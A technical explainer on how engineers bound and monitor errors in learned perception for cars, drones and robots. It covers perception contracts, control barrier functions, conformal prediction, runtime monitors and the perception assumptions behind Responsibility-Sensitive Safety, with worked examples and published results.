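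A correct contract does not guarantee that the car is safe. In 10 of the 40 cells, some training images led the controller to break the invariant, even after the researchers had relaxed it. The contracts for these cells leave out the dangerous estimates, so the network is known to violate those contracts. In particular, when the car is at the edge of the road and facing outwards, LaneNet often fails and the controller drives the car off the road.

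The contract can still help engineers test the network in places where other instruments measure the car's true position. Astorga and colleagues describe a car in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, near the middle lane and pointing towards it. LaneNet detected only two lanes, so the controller acted as if the car were in the left one and held its heading when it should have steered right. At low speed this did not break the invariant, so a test that checked only the car's movements would have missed the mistake. A check against the contract fails even at low speed, because the contract also had to hold at higher speeds, where the same mistake does break the invariant.

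### Finding the conditions in which a controller works

Li, Yang and colleagues used contracts to find out in what light a simulated aircraft can land by camera. The approach starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point, and the aircraft has to stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a wide range of light levels and sun angles, and fit a contract that should cover at least 90% of the perception module's estimates.
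2. Calculate everywhere the aircraft could go if it received any permitted estimate at each step.
3. If some of these paths leave the boxes, divide the starting positions into smaller groups, remove the lighting conditions in which the estimates are worst, and fit a new contract.

After 12 rounds, the algorithm produced a contract that kept the aircraft in the boxes. The remaining lighting conditions did not form a simple range, because at certain sun angles the module worked well in fairly dim light but badly in normal light. The combined glare in normal light made the runway too bright for the module to pick out the features it needed.

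In these conditions, the aircraft stayed in the boxes in all 30 test simulations. In the conditions that the algorithm had removed, it left them in 8 out of 10 simulations. But the proof covers a run only if every estimate in it is permitted, and in the 30 successful runs only 98.6% of estimates were. Each run had roughly 1,000 estimates, so an average of about 14 per run were not permitted. For runs like these, the evidence of safety comes from the simulated landings, and 30 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%, at 95% confidence.

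The same team tested a drone that flies through a series of gates, where perception was so sensitive to fog and light that they aimed for only 70% conformance. The drone still met its safety requirement in all 20 simulations inside the conditions the algorithm chose, and violated it in 19 of 20 outside them. An estimate that breaks the contract is often harmless because the contract has to allow for the worst sequence of errors.

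An invariant set keeps a vehicle within limits, but it doesn't guarantee stability, meaning that the vehicle returns to its course after a gust of wind. Engineers prove stability with a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of how far the system is from its target, which has to keep falling until the system is close. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a contract in which every permitted estimate makes this measure fall.

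For the simplified car, the measure can be the distance from the lane centre. If the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.1 m, the next distance is at most 0.7 times the current one plus 0.18 m. A car that starts at 0.9 m will be within 0.81 m after one step and 0.75 m after two, and this bound approaches 0.6 m. If the error can be 0.4 m, the car may stay at 0.9 m indefinitely, which is still in its lane. Stability requires a more accurate camera.

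Li, Ji and colleagues applied this to the landing aircraft, which had to converge to within 3.6 m of its ideal path. Their algorithm again removed conditions until it could prove the result. They used computer-generated images and Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with varied light and snow, and found a set of workable conditions for each. Engineers can use such a set as an operational design domain, derived from the controller and the measured errors instead of chosen by judgement. However, it covers only the factors they varied, and the evidence of conformance still comes from sampled images.

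### Correcting the estimate while driving

A car on an ordinary road doesn't know its true state, so it can't check its estimates against a contract directly. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore invert the contract. Given an estimate, the inverse is the set of all true states in which the contract permits that estimate. If the module conforms to the contract, the car's true state must be in this set.

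The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest of these states. If the camera estimates that the car ahead is 20 m away, and the inverse contains true distances from 15 to 24 m, the controller uses 15 m, because braking that is hard enough at 15 m is also hard enough at 24 m.

The proof requires that any command that is safe in a riskier state also be safe in a less risky one. This is reasonable for distance to the car ahead, but harder to satisfy for position in a lane, because there is danger on both sides. If the inverse contained every offset from −0.9 to 0.9 m in the simplified example, a command chosen for a car at the right edge would move the car 0.27 m to the left. If the car were actually at the left edge, it would leave its lane. The inverse therefore has to be narrow enough to determine which way to steer.

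Miao and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator on a car that keeps its lane behind another vehicle. LaneNet found the lane and a second network found the vehicle ahead. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of them chosen to be extreme. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but with the networks it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane in 45, all but those in clear weather.

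The correction made 33 of the 45 safe (73%), and the 9 that were already safe stayed safe. In the recovered scenarios, the car took an average of 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so it did not stay safe by driving very slowly or stopping.

In the other 12 scenarios, conformance failed because the true state was outside the set at some point in the logs. The researchers had trained a network to produce the inverse, using about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states, rather than calculating it from a proved contract. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. That is a weak basis for a guarantee about a whole drive, although many of the misses probably do no harm.

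The result also depended on the controller. Of 15 unsafe scenarios, the correction made all 15 safe with the simplest steering method, 12 with another, and 6 with the third. This may be because each controller takes the car through different states. The researchers collected their training data while a safe controller was driving, so it may include few examples of the positions that a badly steered car gets into.

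### Building the error bound into the controller

A perception contract takes the controller as given and limits the errors. Engineers can instead fix a limit on the errors and change the controller to tolerate them. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) does this with a *control barrier function*, h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. A filter changes the controller's command only as much as needed to keep h from falling faster than a certain rate. That rate shrinks to zero at the edge, so the system slows down as it approaches the edge and doesn't cross it.

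For example, suppose a robot driving towards a wall must stay at least 1 m away. If x is its distance from the wall, h = x − 1. If h may fall by at most half its value per second, the robot's speed can be at most 0.5(x − 1). At 5 m, that is 2 m/s. If the robot has only an estimate x̂, with an error of up to ε, the limit becomes 0.5(x̂ − 1 − ε). With an ε of 1 m, the robot slows to 1.5 m/s when its estimate is 5 m. It stops when the estimate is 2 m, although the wall may be 3 m away.

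The general condition on the command u is

(change in h without the command) + (effect of u on h) − ε(c₁ + c₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(h)

where every term uses the estimate, α(h) is the fastest permitted fall, and c₁ and c₂ measure how much the other terms could differ at the true state. Dean and colleagues prove that a controller that meets this condition keeps the system safe, provided that the error really is within ε. When ε is zero, the condition is essentially the ordinary one for perfect perception.

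The term with ‖u‖ grows with the size of the command because the command's effect is uncertain. If ε is large, this uncertainty can outweigh the command's whole effect on h. Then no command provably helps, and there may be no command that satisfies the condition. In practice, engineers often let the filter violate the condition at a heavy penalty. The filter then always returns a command, but the guarantee can lapse when the uncertainty is greatest.

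Later filters handle the margin differently. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes one with two adjustable settings, and proves that it stays safe if the error is small enough. Very high settings make the command swing sharply in response to tiny changes in the estimate. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, compared several filters on a simulated drone that had to fly around an obstacle. Each filter had 1,000 flights, and these are the results for the larger of two reported error levels:

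| Filter | Collisions | Ran out of time | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 0% | 4.33 s |
| Ordinary barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s |
| Robust, low settings | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 s |
| Robust, high settings | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s |
| Robust, settings adjusted in flight | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s |
| Command must be safe for every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s |
| Rober and colleagues' worst-case filter | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s |
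| Rober and colleagues' learned filter | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s |

The comparison does not include Dean and colleagues' original filter, which can be difficult or impossible to construct when errors are large.

A filter that requires one command to be safe for every possible state can keep a drone from committing to a direction when an obstacle is straight ahead, because the drone should go left from some of its possible positions and right from others. Rober and colleagues avoid this by taking the worst case only for the part of the safety condition that doesn't depend on the command. They calculate the command's effect from the estimated state, so the drone goes to one side. Safety is then no longer automatic, but a quick calculation after each command can often confirm it. Their learned filter replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network, which is faster and less cautious but comes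 with no proof.

The researchers also tested the learned filter on a robot dog that had to walk past two obstacles. The dog's estimate of how far it had walked was up to 18% too low, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The dog collided in 3 of 10 runs with an ordinary filter and in none of 10 with the learned filter. Ten runs with each filter is limited evidence, though the results agree with the simulations. The researchers also knew about both errors in advance and had set the error limit to cover them.

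A fixed limit on error is hardest to justify when the camera sees something unfamiliar. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) widens the margin when the perception network is less certain. It measures uncertainty by, for example, training several networks and checking how much their outputs differ. It finds the largest ratio of error to uncertainty in calibration data, then multiplies that ratio by the current uncertainty to set the margin while the robot runs. If the ratio is 2, an uncertainty of 0.1 gives a margin of 0.2, and 0.5 gives a margin of 1.

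In simulation, this method kept a small racing car and a four-legged robot safe with unfamiliar sensor data. But it assumes that the ratio still holds for such data, which nobody has proved. Before calculating the ratio, Yun and Azizan also remove calibration examples with unusual uncertainty scores, because an example with a real error but almost no uncertainty would make the margin enormous. The network is confidently wrong in such examples, and if it is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image, the margin will be too small.

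## Robots that avoid obstacles: error bounds from calibration data

A bound taken from past errors, like the largest ratio in Yun and Azizan's calibration data, may be too small for the next image. *Conformal prediction* is a way to choose the bound so that the chance of this is known, without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution such as a bell curve.

Suppose engineers have measured N errors of a robot's perception module by comparing its estimates with the ground truth, and they accept a risk ε that the next error will exceed the bound. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, give the rule:

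1. Sort the N errors from smallest to largest.
2. Calculate k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
3. Use the k-th smallest error as the bound. If k is greater than N, the bound is infinite.

With 99 errors and a 5% risk, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.4 m, the next error will be at most 0.4 m with at least 95% probability.

The rule works because it uses only the order of the errors. If the next error is no different in kind from the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 95% chance of being in the first 95, at or below the bound. Errors above the bound can be any size, so a robot with a bound of 0.4 m may occasionally be wrong by 5 m.

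### Exchangeability

The rule assumes *exchangeability*, which means that if someone shuffled the 99 old errors together with the new one, nobody could tell from the values which was new. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it more precisely as the joint distribution of all the errors staying the same under every reordering. Independent errors from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, although they aren't independent.

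If a camera lens gathers dust, the newest error tends to be the largest, so the errors aren't exchangeable. They also aren't exchangeable if the 99 errors come from consecutive images in one room and the next comes from another room.

Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. They have only one set, and its errors may be unusually small. With 99 errors per set, about one set in 20 gives a bound that covers less than 91% of new errors. Engineers can allow for this by setting ε in the rule below the risk they accept.

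### One step, one run, one room

A 95% bound on the next error applies only to that step, not to a whole run. If a run has 100 steps and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them stay within the bound is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

To keep the risk for the whole run at 5%, engineers can allow a risk of 0.05% at each step. The chance that at least one step goes wrong is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so this works even if the errors come in clusters. But the rule then gives a finite bound only if

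⌈(N + 1) × 0.9995⌉ ≤ N

which requires at least 1,999 calibration errors. With exactly 1,999, the bound is the largest of them, so a single freak image can set the robot's margin. If errors at the start of a run differ in kind from errors later on, each step needs its own 1,999 examples, and the engineers have to record 1,999 runs.

A better method is to treat each run as one example and record only its largest error, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do for predictions of a pedestrian's path. For a 5% risk, 19 runs are enough to give a finite bound. The runs must be exchangeable with one another, but the images within a run can be arbitrarily similar.

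Neither calculation shows that the robot is safe in a particular place. Suppose a robot has no trouble in 95 out of 100 homes, but fails every day in the other five because they have glass tables. The robot is safe with 95% probability in a randomly chosen home, but that probability doesn't apply to a home known to have a glass table.

### A robot chooses what it sees next

When a robot acts on its estimates, its movements determine where it takes its next image. If engineers collect calibration images while a robot walks around chairs, then use them to widen its safety margin, the robot will take different routes and see the chairs from different angles. Because the calibration changed the robot's routes, the old errors and the new ones are no longer exchangeable.

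Dixit and colleagues avoid this by making the bound independent of the route. Their robot uses a ready-made neural network that draws a box around each obstacle. They simulated 400 rooms, each 8 m square with one to five chairs, and ran the network from 2,000 positions in each room. The error for a room is the smallest amount by which they must extend every box, on all sides, so that at every position the boxes enclose all the chairs visible from there. Each room therefore gives one error, and they apply the rule to 400 errors instead of 800,000.

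The researchers chose a target of 85% safe rooms and tightened ε so that the calibration data would meet this target with 99% confidence. This gave a bound of 0.73 m. A standard calibration, which averaged over positions instead of taking the worst one, gave a bound of 0.02 m.

Boxes with an extra 0.73 m on every side could block a whole room. The robot therefore combines its views and treats a spot as occupied only if every view so far has put it inside a box. This is safe as long as every view's boxes enclose the chairs. A planner then keeps the robot in space known to be free and rules out any movement that would leave it unable to avoid a collision.

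In simulation, the robot with the worst-case bound had no collisions in 100 new rooms. With the averaged bound, it mistook part of a chair for free space in 54% of rooms and collided in 14%. The researchers then made the planner put more weight on getting closer to the goal. With this setting, the averaged bound led to the same kind of mistake in 64% of rooms, but to collisions in only 2%. The worst-case bound led to such mistakes in 2% of rooms and to no collisions. The safety of the averaged method therefore depended on a planner setting unrelated to perception.

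They then tested a four-legged robot in 30 real layouts. With the worst-case bound, it was safe in 27 of them. With the averaged bound, it mistook occupied space for free space in every layout and hit a chair in half of them. The difference is large, but 3 failures in 30 with the worst-case bound are compatible with a true failure rate from about 2% to 27%, so the trials can't confirm the 15% limit. The real rooms also had four to eight chairs, more than most of the simulated ones, so strictly the guarantee didn't apply to them.

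The extra margin leaves the robot less room to move, so a 1.8 m gap between chairs gave it a corridor of only about 0.4 m. Retraining the network on similar rooms can reduce the margin, but a room used for retraining can't also be used for calibration. With 400 rooms, an even split worked best, and the robot reached its goal in 94% of trials. With 300 rooms for retraining and only 100 for calibration, the margin grew to 0.93 m and the success rate fell to 76%.

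The guarantee still assumes that the robot's future rooms come from the same distribution as the 400 and that nothing in them moves. The worst case also covers only the sampled positions, which the planner uses too, not the points between them.

Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, also take the worst case over positions, but within one known environment. They place a grid over the possible states and calculate a conformal error bound at each grid point. They add an allowance for states between grid points to the largest of these bounds, and use the total everywhere. A control barrier function, like the one Dean and colleagues use, then keeps the vehicle safe for any error within this total.

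This requires several strong assumptions:

- Engineers can collect repeated sensor readings at every grid point, for example from a simulator.
- The noise in each state has a distribution that never changes.
- Without noise, a sensor reading would be enough to work out the vehicle's state.
- There is a known limit on how fast the reading can change as the vehicle moves, and on how fast the network's estimate can change with the reading.

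The limit on how fast readings change is doubtful near corners. If a car with a laser scanner moves slightly, a beam that was hitting the near wall can pass the corner and hit another wall several metres further away.

The team simulated a small racing car in a hallway 1.5 m wide, with random noise on each of its 64 laser beams. The car stayed safe in 93 of 100 runs with the team's method, and in 16 with an ordinary barrier function that treated the estimate as correct. The proof guarantees much less than this, a 75% chance of safety between one control update and the next, and (0.75)ᵐ over m updates. The published settings imply at least one update every hundredth of a second, so a 30-second run has at least 3,000 updates, and the guaranteed probability of safety for the whole run is practically zero.

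### When the distribution shifts

If conditions change after calibration, the loss of coverage depends on how much they change. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), a paper on speeding up optimisation software, proves a simple limit on this loss. If the old and new distributions differ by at most ρ in the probability they give to any event, a bound with coverage 1 − α still has coverage of at least 1 − α − ρ.

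Suppose the calibration images include no fog, and 10% of the new images are foggy but the rest are like the calibration images. Then ρ is 0.1, and a 95% bound may cover only 85% of the new errors. No larger bound computed from the old data can guarantee 95% coverage, because those data don't show how large the errors in fog can be. If only 2% of the new images were foggy, engineers could restore 95% coverage by calibrating for 97%.

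*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a run-time monitor that uses this kind of enlargement. The monitor predicts the system's path, surrounds it with an enlarged conformal bound, and triggers a safety override if any path within the bound would break a rule. It works only if the shift is no larger than the engineers allowed for. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, recommends similar methods for the gap between simulation and reality, which matters for any robot calibrated in simulated rooms.

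*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) distinguishes methods that prepare for a shift from methods that react to it. To prepare, engineers give more weight to calibration examples that will be more common in use. This requires knowing how much more common each will be, which is very hard to work out for complex inputs such as camera images. To react, a program widens the error bound after the bound has failed too often. That can work for predicting where a pedestrian will go, because the robot sees where the pedestrian went a moment later. It is harder for perception, since the robot may never learn whether it perceived the scene correctly. The guarantee is also typically an average over time, so the failures could be concentrated in a short period, such as one foggy morning.

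Shifts caused by the robot's own policy are more predictable, because engineers know how they are changing the policy. In the method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, the margin for the next policy has to be at least

q + β × (largest change in any command)

where q is the conformal bound under the present policy, and β limits how far a pedestrian's path can move for each unit of change in the car's commands. If q is 0.8 m, β is 3 and no command changes by more than 0.1, the next margin is 1.1 m. The engineers then record pedestrians under the new policy and calculate q again.

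They need a safe initial margin, such as 2 m, before they have any data. Recordings can suggest a value for β but can't rule out a more sudden reaction.

Two papers from 2026 extend this approach. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* adds a similar allowance to controllers that use barrier or Lyapunov functions. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* deals with several agents, where changing one agent's margin can change how the others behave and so invalidate the old bounds.

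### Landing a drone

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023), a drone checked whether an estimate was good enough to act on. The drone had to find a landing pad by camera and switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high around the pad's position. A motion-capture system gave the drone its own position but not the pad's. The main source of error was that the camera images lagged behind the motion-capture data.

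The researchers trained a neural network on 5,000 measurements to produce an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. The network is an inverse perception contract, like the one Miao and colleagues later used for a car. If the ellipsoid fits inside the box, the drone lands. If it is too large, the drone moves closer by flying to the ellipsoid's near surface, where it shouldn't touch the pad, and measures again.

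The drone landed safely from all 10 starting set-ups, but missed the box in 9 of the 10 when it relied on every estimate. The difference is clear, although 10 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

This method doesn't use conformal prediction. It has a theorem that limits how often the ellipsoid misses the pad, but the limit gets looser as the network gets larger relative to the data. The network has about twice as many adjustable numbers as training examples, so the theorem probably guarantees very little here. The better evidence is a test on new flights, in which the ellipsoid missed the pad in 0.19% of measurements. (Each test had only about 300 measurements, so even that figure is imprecise.)

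In the same test, a small shift raised the miss rate to 11.05%. The researchers kept the same camera, drone and pad but increased the number of images waiting in the camera's buffer from one to five, which made the images lag further behind.

### Combining several monitors

A proof often depends on several assumptions, and an alarm for each of them doesn't tell the operator how likely the robot is to stay safe. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, combines them in three steps:

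1. Prove that the system is safe if a logical combination of assumptions holds, such as "A₁ and A₂".
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that outputs a probability, and adjust it on test data so that an assumption given 80% really holds about 80% of the time.
3. Combine the probabilities according to the logic. For "A₁ and A₂", the simplest way is to multiply them, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

An average would be a poor choice for step 3. If one assumption certainly holds and the other certainly doesn't, the average is 0.5 even though the proof doesn't apply.

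The researchers tested this on a version of the simulated hill-climbing car that Peper and colleagues used, and on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. In both, one monitor estimated whether the proof covered the vehicle's state, and the other checked whether recent measurements were consistent with the proof's model. The underwater vehicle had a 33% chance of a stuck fin, in which case the model was wrong.

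The table gives the chance that each method assigns higher confidence before a safe outcome than before an unsafe one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Source of confidence | Car on a hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.699 | 0.796 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.674 | 0.659 |
| Weighted average | 0.742 | 0.807 |
| Product | 0.784 | 0.821 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.764 | 0.829 |
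| Bayesian estimate from both | 0.760 | 0.917 |

Every combination did better than either monitor alone. The last two methods need data from running both monitors together, while the product lets separate teams develop and adjust their own monitors.

The assumptions were also well chosen. When they failed, the car reached the top in only 18% of cases, and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in only 6%. If the vehicles had usually been safe even when the assumptions failed, a perfect monitor of the assumptions would have raised many needless alarms.

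The confidence values were less reliable. In the worst range, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both tests. Making the monitors more cautious fixed this for the underwater vehicle but hardly helped the car, where some of the highest confidence values were still too high. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor for early warnings rather than for final decisions about safety.

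Multiplying also treats the assumptions as independent. This matters most for backup sensors. Suppose a robot is safe if at least one of two cameras works, and each works 90% of the time. At least one works 99% of the time if they fail independently, but only 90% if they always fail together, for example because fog blinds both. In that case, the combined monitor would understate the risk by a factor of ten.

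### Monitoring learned representations

In many newer robots, a neural network turns each image into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers, and the robot acts on that without producing an explicit estimate such as "2 m from the wall". *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the embeddings directly. An engineer supplies reference images of a condition, such as an empty gripper. The monitor treats the condition as true when the current embedding is close enough to that of any reference image. Engineers can combine conditions into rules about time, such as "always A" or "A, then B".

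In one example the threshold is 0.409, and the distances in four successive images are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last is over the threshold, so the monitor reports that the robot has picked something up.

To set the threshold, the researchers take several demonstrations, record the largest distance at which the condition was actually true in each, and apply the conformal rule to those distances. On a simulated car, the monitor caught 93% of true cases with this threshold, up from 83% with a threshold chosen for the best overall balance, but the share of its detections that were correct fell from 87% to 79%.

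A looser threshold is appropriate for a condition such as "near the obstacle", where a missed case is dangerous. It is wrong for a condition that has to stay true, such as "the gripper is holding the glass", because it makes the monitor more likely to report that the glass is still held after the gripper has dropped it.

On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor agreed with human labels on 94% of images and got the order of the stages right in 4 of 5 recordings. In the fifth, different stages had similar embeddings. The monitor therefore depends on whether the network has learned to separate the situations that matter for safety. The conformal rule can't correct a network that hasn't. It can only loosen the threshold, which makes the monitor confuse those situations more often.

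### Failure rates by situation

A monitor or a safety margin that relies on one overall error rate can be badly wrong in a rare situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "foggy, at dawn or dusk", and estimate a component's failure rate separately in each. They tested this on a network that detects people in photographs taken from cars:

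| Situation | People in the images | Found | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

The overall detection rate is precise, but it is far too high for fog at dawn or dusk. Twenty-two people is a small sample, and some may be in the same photograph, but even a generous estimate based on 5 detections out of 22 puts the rate in those conditions below 50%.

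The estimates start from an assumed rate of 50%, which carries as much weight as two observations. This assumption makes little difference with thousands of observations but a lot with very few. The foggy night images contain only one truck, which went undetected. The method estimates a detection rate of 33% instead of zero and marks it as highly uncertain. An engineer could respond by collecting more images of foggy nights or by not allowing the car to drive on such nights.

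The car also has to recognise which situation it is in. If it is 80% sure that it is raining, the method counts a failure as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. When Herd and colleagues deliberately mislabelled clear-day results as foggy, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. A few wrong labels were enough to cause this because there were so few real foggy results.

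The method assumes that within each situation, the failure rate is constant and outcomes are exchangeable. Defining situations more narrowly makes this more plausible but leaves less data for each. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 situations, and a conformal bound with a 5% risk would need at least 19 examples of each. The method gives no estimate for situations that nobody listed.

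## A safe-distance rule for automated cars and the sensing it takes for granted

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. The safety proof assumes that the car knows where other road users are and how fast they are moving. The paper deals with perception errors separately, in an argument about failure rates.

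### Never causing a crash

RSS guarantees that a car which follows its rules will never cause a crash, but not that it will never be in one. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop the cars beside it from swerving into it, and the only sure way to avoid that position is not to drive.

There are five rules:

- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Give way when necessary, even with the right of way.
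- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

The mathematics turns these into safe distances and a *proper response*, usually braking, to make when a distance becomes unsafe. A road user who doesn't respond this way is responsible for any crash that follows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everyone responded properly, there would be no crashes.

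The guarantee depends on how RSS defines responsibility. Suppose a pedestrian steps out against a red light, and a car with a green light is too close to stop. Under RSS the car isn't responsible, so the guarantee holds even if the car hits the pedestrian. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) raises a different objection, that RSS can assign responsibility badly when a car's departure from its proper response happens to help another road user.

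### The minimum following distance

The first rule gives the best-known formula. It imagines that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows for. The car behind happens to be accelerating, takes a moment to react, and then brakes only as hard as it is sure it can. To avoid a crash, the gap at the start must be at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

or zero if that is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The response time is ρ, a is the most the rear car may accelerate during it, b is the least it will then brake, and B is the most the front car will brake.

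Suppose both cars are doing 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s².

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| vρ | travel during the response time at the present speed | 12.5 m |
| ½aρ² | extra travel from accelerating | 0.4 m |
| (v + aρ)²/2b | braking to a stop from 26.5 m/s | 87.8 m |
| −u²/2B | the front car's own stopping distance | −39.1 m |
| d | minimum gap | 61.6 m |

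The formula compares only the two cars' stopping positions. This is enough if the front car brakes harder, because once the cars have the same speed, the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The smallest gap is therefore either the initial gap or the final one.

The proof covers a whole drive by induction, much like the invariant-set argument for lane keeping. While the gap is safe, the rule doesn't restrict how the car drives. When the gap becomes unsafe, the car has ρ seconds before it must brake at b or harder, and it keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Since no such episode ends in a crash, the whole drive is free of crashes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved that no collisions occur in this direction of travel, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

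Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a case that the formula misses, in a study funded by Intel, then Mobileye's owner. If the rear car has the better brakes, the two can collide midway even though the calculated stopping points are in the right order. Take the same speeds, but let the rear car brake at 8 and the front car at 4. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero, but the rear car closes in by about 2.4 m before its better brakes take effect. Koopman and colleagues added a term for this. (The original proof had assumed that the front car brakes harder, so the proof is correct but doesn't cover this case.)

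### When an input is wrong

Suppose the sensor reports that the car in front is travelling at 25 m/s, but its true speed is 23 m/s. The car in front will stop in a shorter distance than the reported speed implies, so the minimum gap is 67.6 m, not the 61.6 m calculated from the sensor reading. A following car that keeps a gap of 61.6 m is applying the rule correctly to the reported speed, but it is 6 m too close. In the worst case, it hits the stopped car at about 7 m/s (25 km/h).

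Other errors can matter more:

| What the car has wrong | Assumed | Actual | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 61.6 m |
| Front car's speed | 25 m/s | 23 m/s | 67.6 m |
| Its own speed | 25 m/s | 26 m/s | 68.8 m |
| Front car's hardest braking | 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 69.4 m |
| Its own weakest braking | 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 90.9 m |

An error in the measured gap counts metre for metre. RSS "simply assumes that distance is known", as Koopman and colleagues put it.

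The road surface causes the largest errors. In one of their examples, also at 25 m/s, a car that can brake at 0.6 g or more needs a gap of 40.5 m behind a car that brakes at up to 1 g. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, it needs 695 m. Nobody would accept a gap that long on a dry road, so they propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, such as "flat and dry" or "icy hill", and proving safety separately in each. As in Herd and colleagues' method, the car then has to recognise which region it is in, but it can choose a cautious one when unsure.

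Missing another car altogether is probably a greater danger than measuring it slightly wrong, because the formula then has no speed or distance to use for that car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that an automated car driving for comfort usually stays well clear of the minimum distance, which leaves room for small errors. If the error has a known limit, the automated car can also put the worst case into the formula, much as Miao and colleagues' car did.

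### What IEEE 2846 covers

The values of a, b, B and ρ are assumptions about how people and cars behave, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them. A high B covers more drivers but makes the car leave larger gaps. If B were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as a stationary object, and the gap in the example would grow to 100.7 m.

IEEE 2846-2022, a technical standard from the engineers' association IEEE, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that a developer's safety model has to consider in a set of driving scenarios. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of a driver passing a pedestrian. People judge from experience what a pedestrian is likely to do, rather than allowing for a sideways leap into the road at any moment.

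The standard makes these assumptions explicit but does not specify how well the car must perceive its surroundings. IEEE's working group says that perception errors are out of scope and that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. A later amendment, 2846a-2025, also excludes perception errors. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, explains how to choose and validate values for the assumptions, but these are still assumptions about other road users. A safety model could therefore meet the standard in a car whose cameras fail to detect a pedestrian.

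Robotics researchers often divide the problem in the same way. *Policy Library CBF* (2026), which presents a run-time safety method for robots, assumes the robot has already built a cautious map of where it can safely go. Its analysis depends on that map being valid.

### Missed objects and phantom objects

Mobileye aims for no failures in driving decisions, which leaves perception as the main source of risk. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) proposes counting a sensing failure only if it could stop the car from following Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Missing an object 50 m from the road wouldn't count, because the car would have driven the same way if it had detected the object.

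The 2017 paper distinguishes two kinds of dangerous mistake. In a *miss*, the car treats a dangerous situation as safe. In a *ghost*, it treats a safe situation as dangerous, and may brake hard at high speed with another car close behind. A small measurement error can cause a miss. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s approaches a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead, and its sensors place the vehicle 5 m to one side of its true position, outside the lane. The error is only 3.3% of the distance, but the car keeps going when it should already be braking at 3 m/s².

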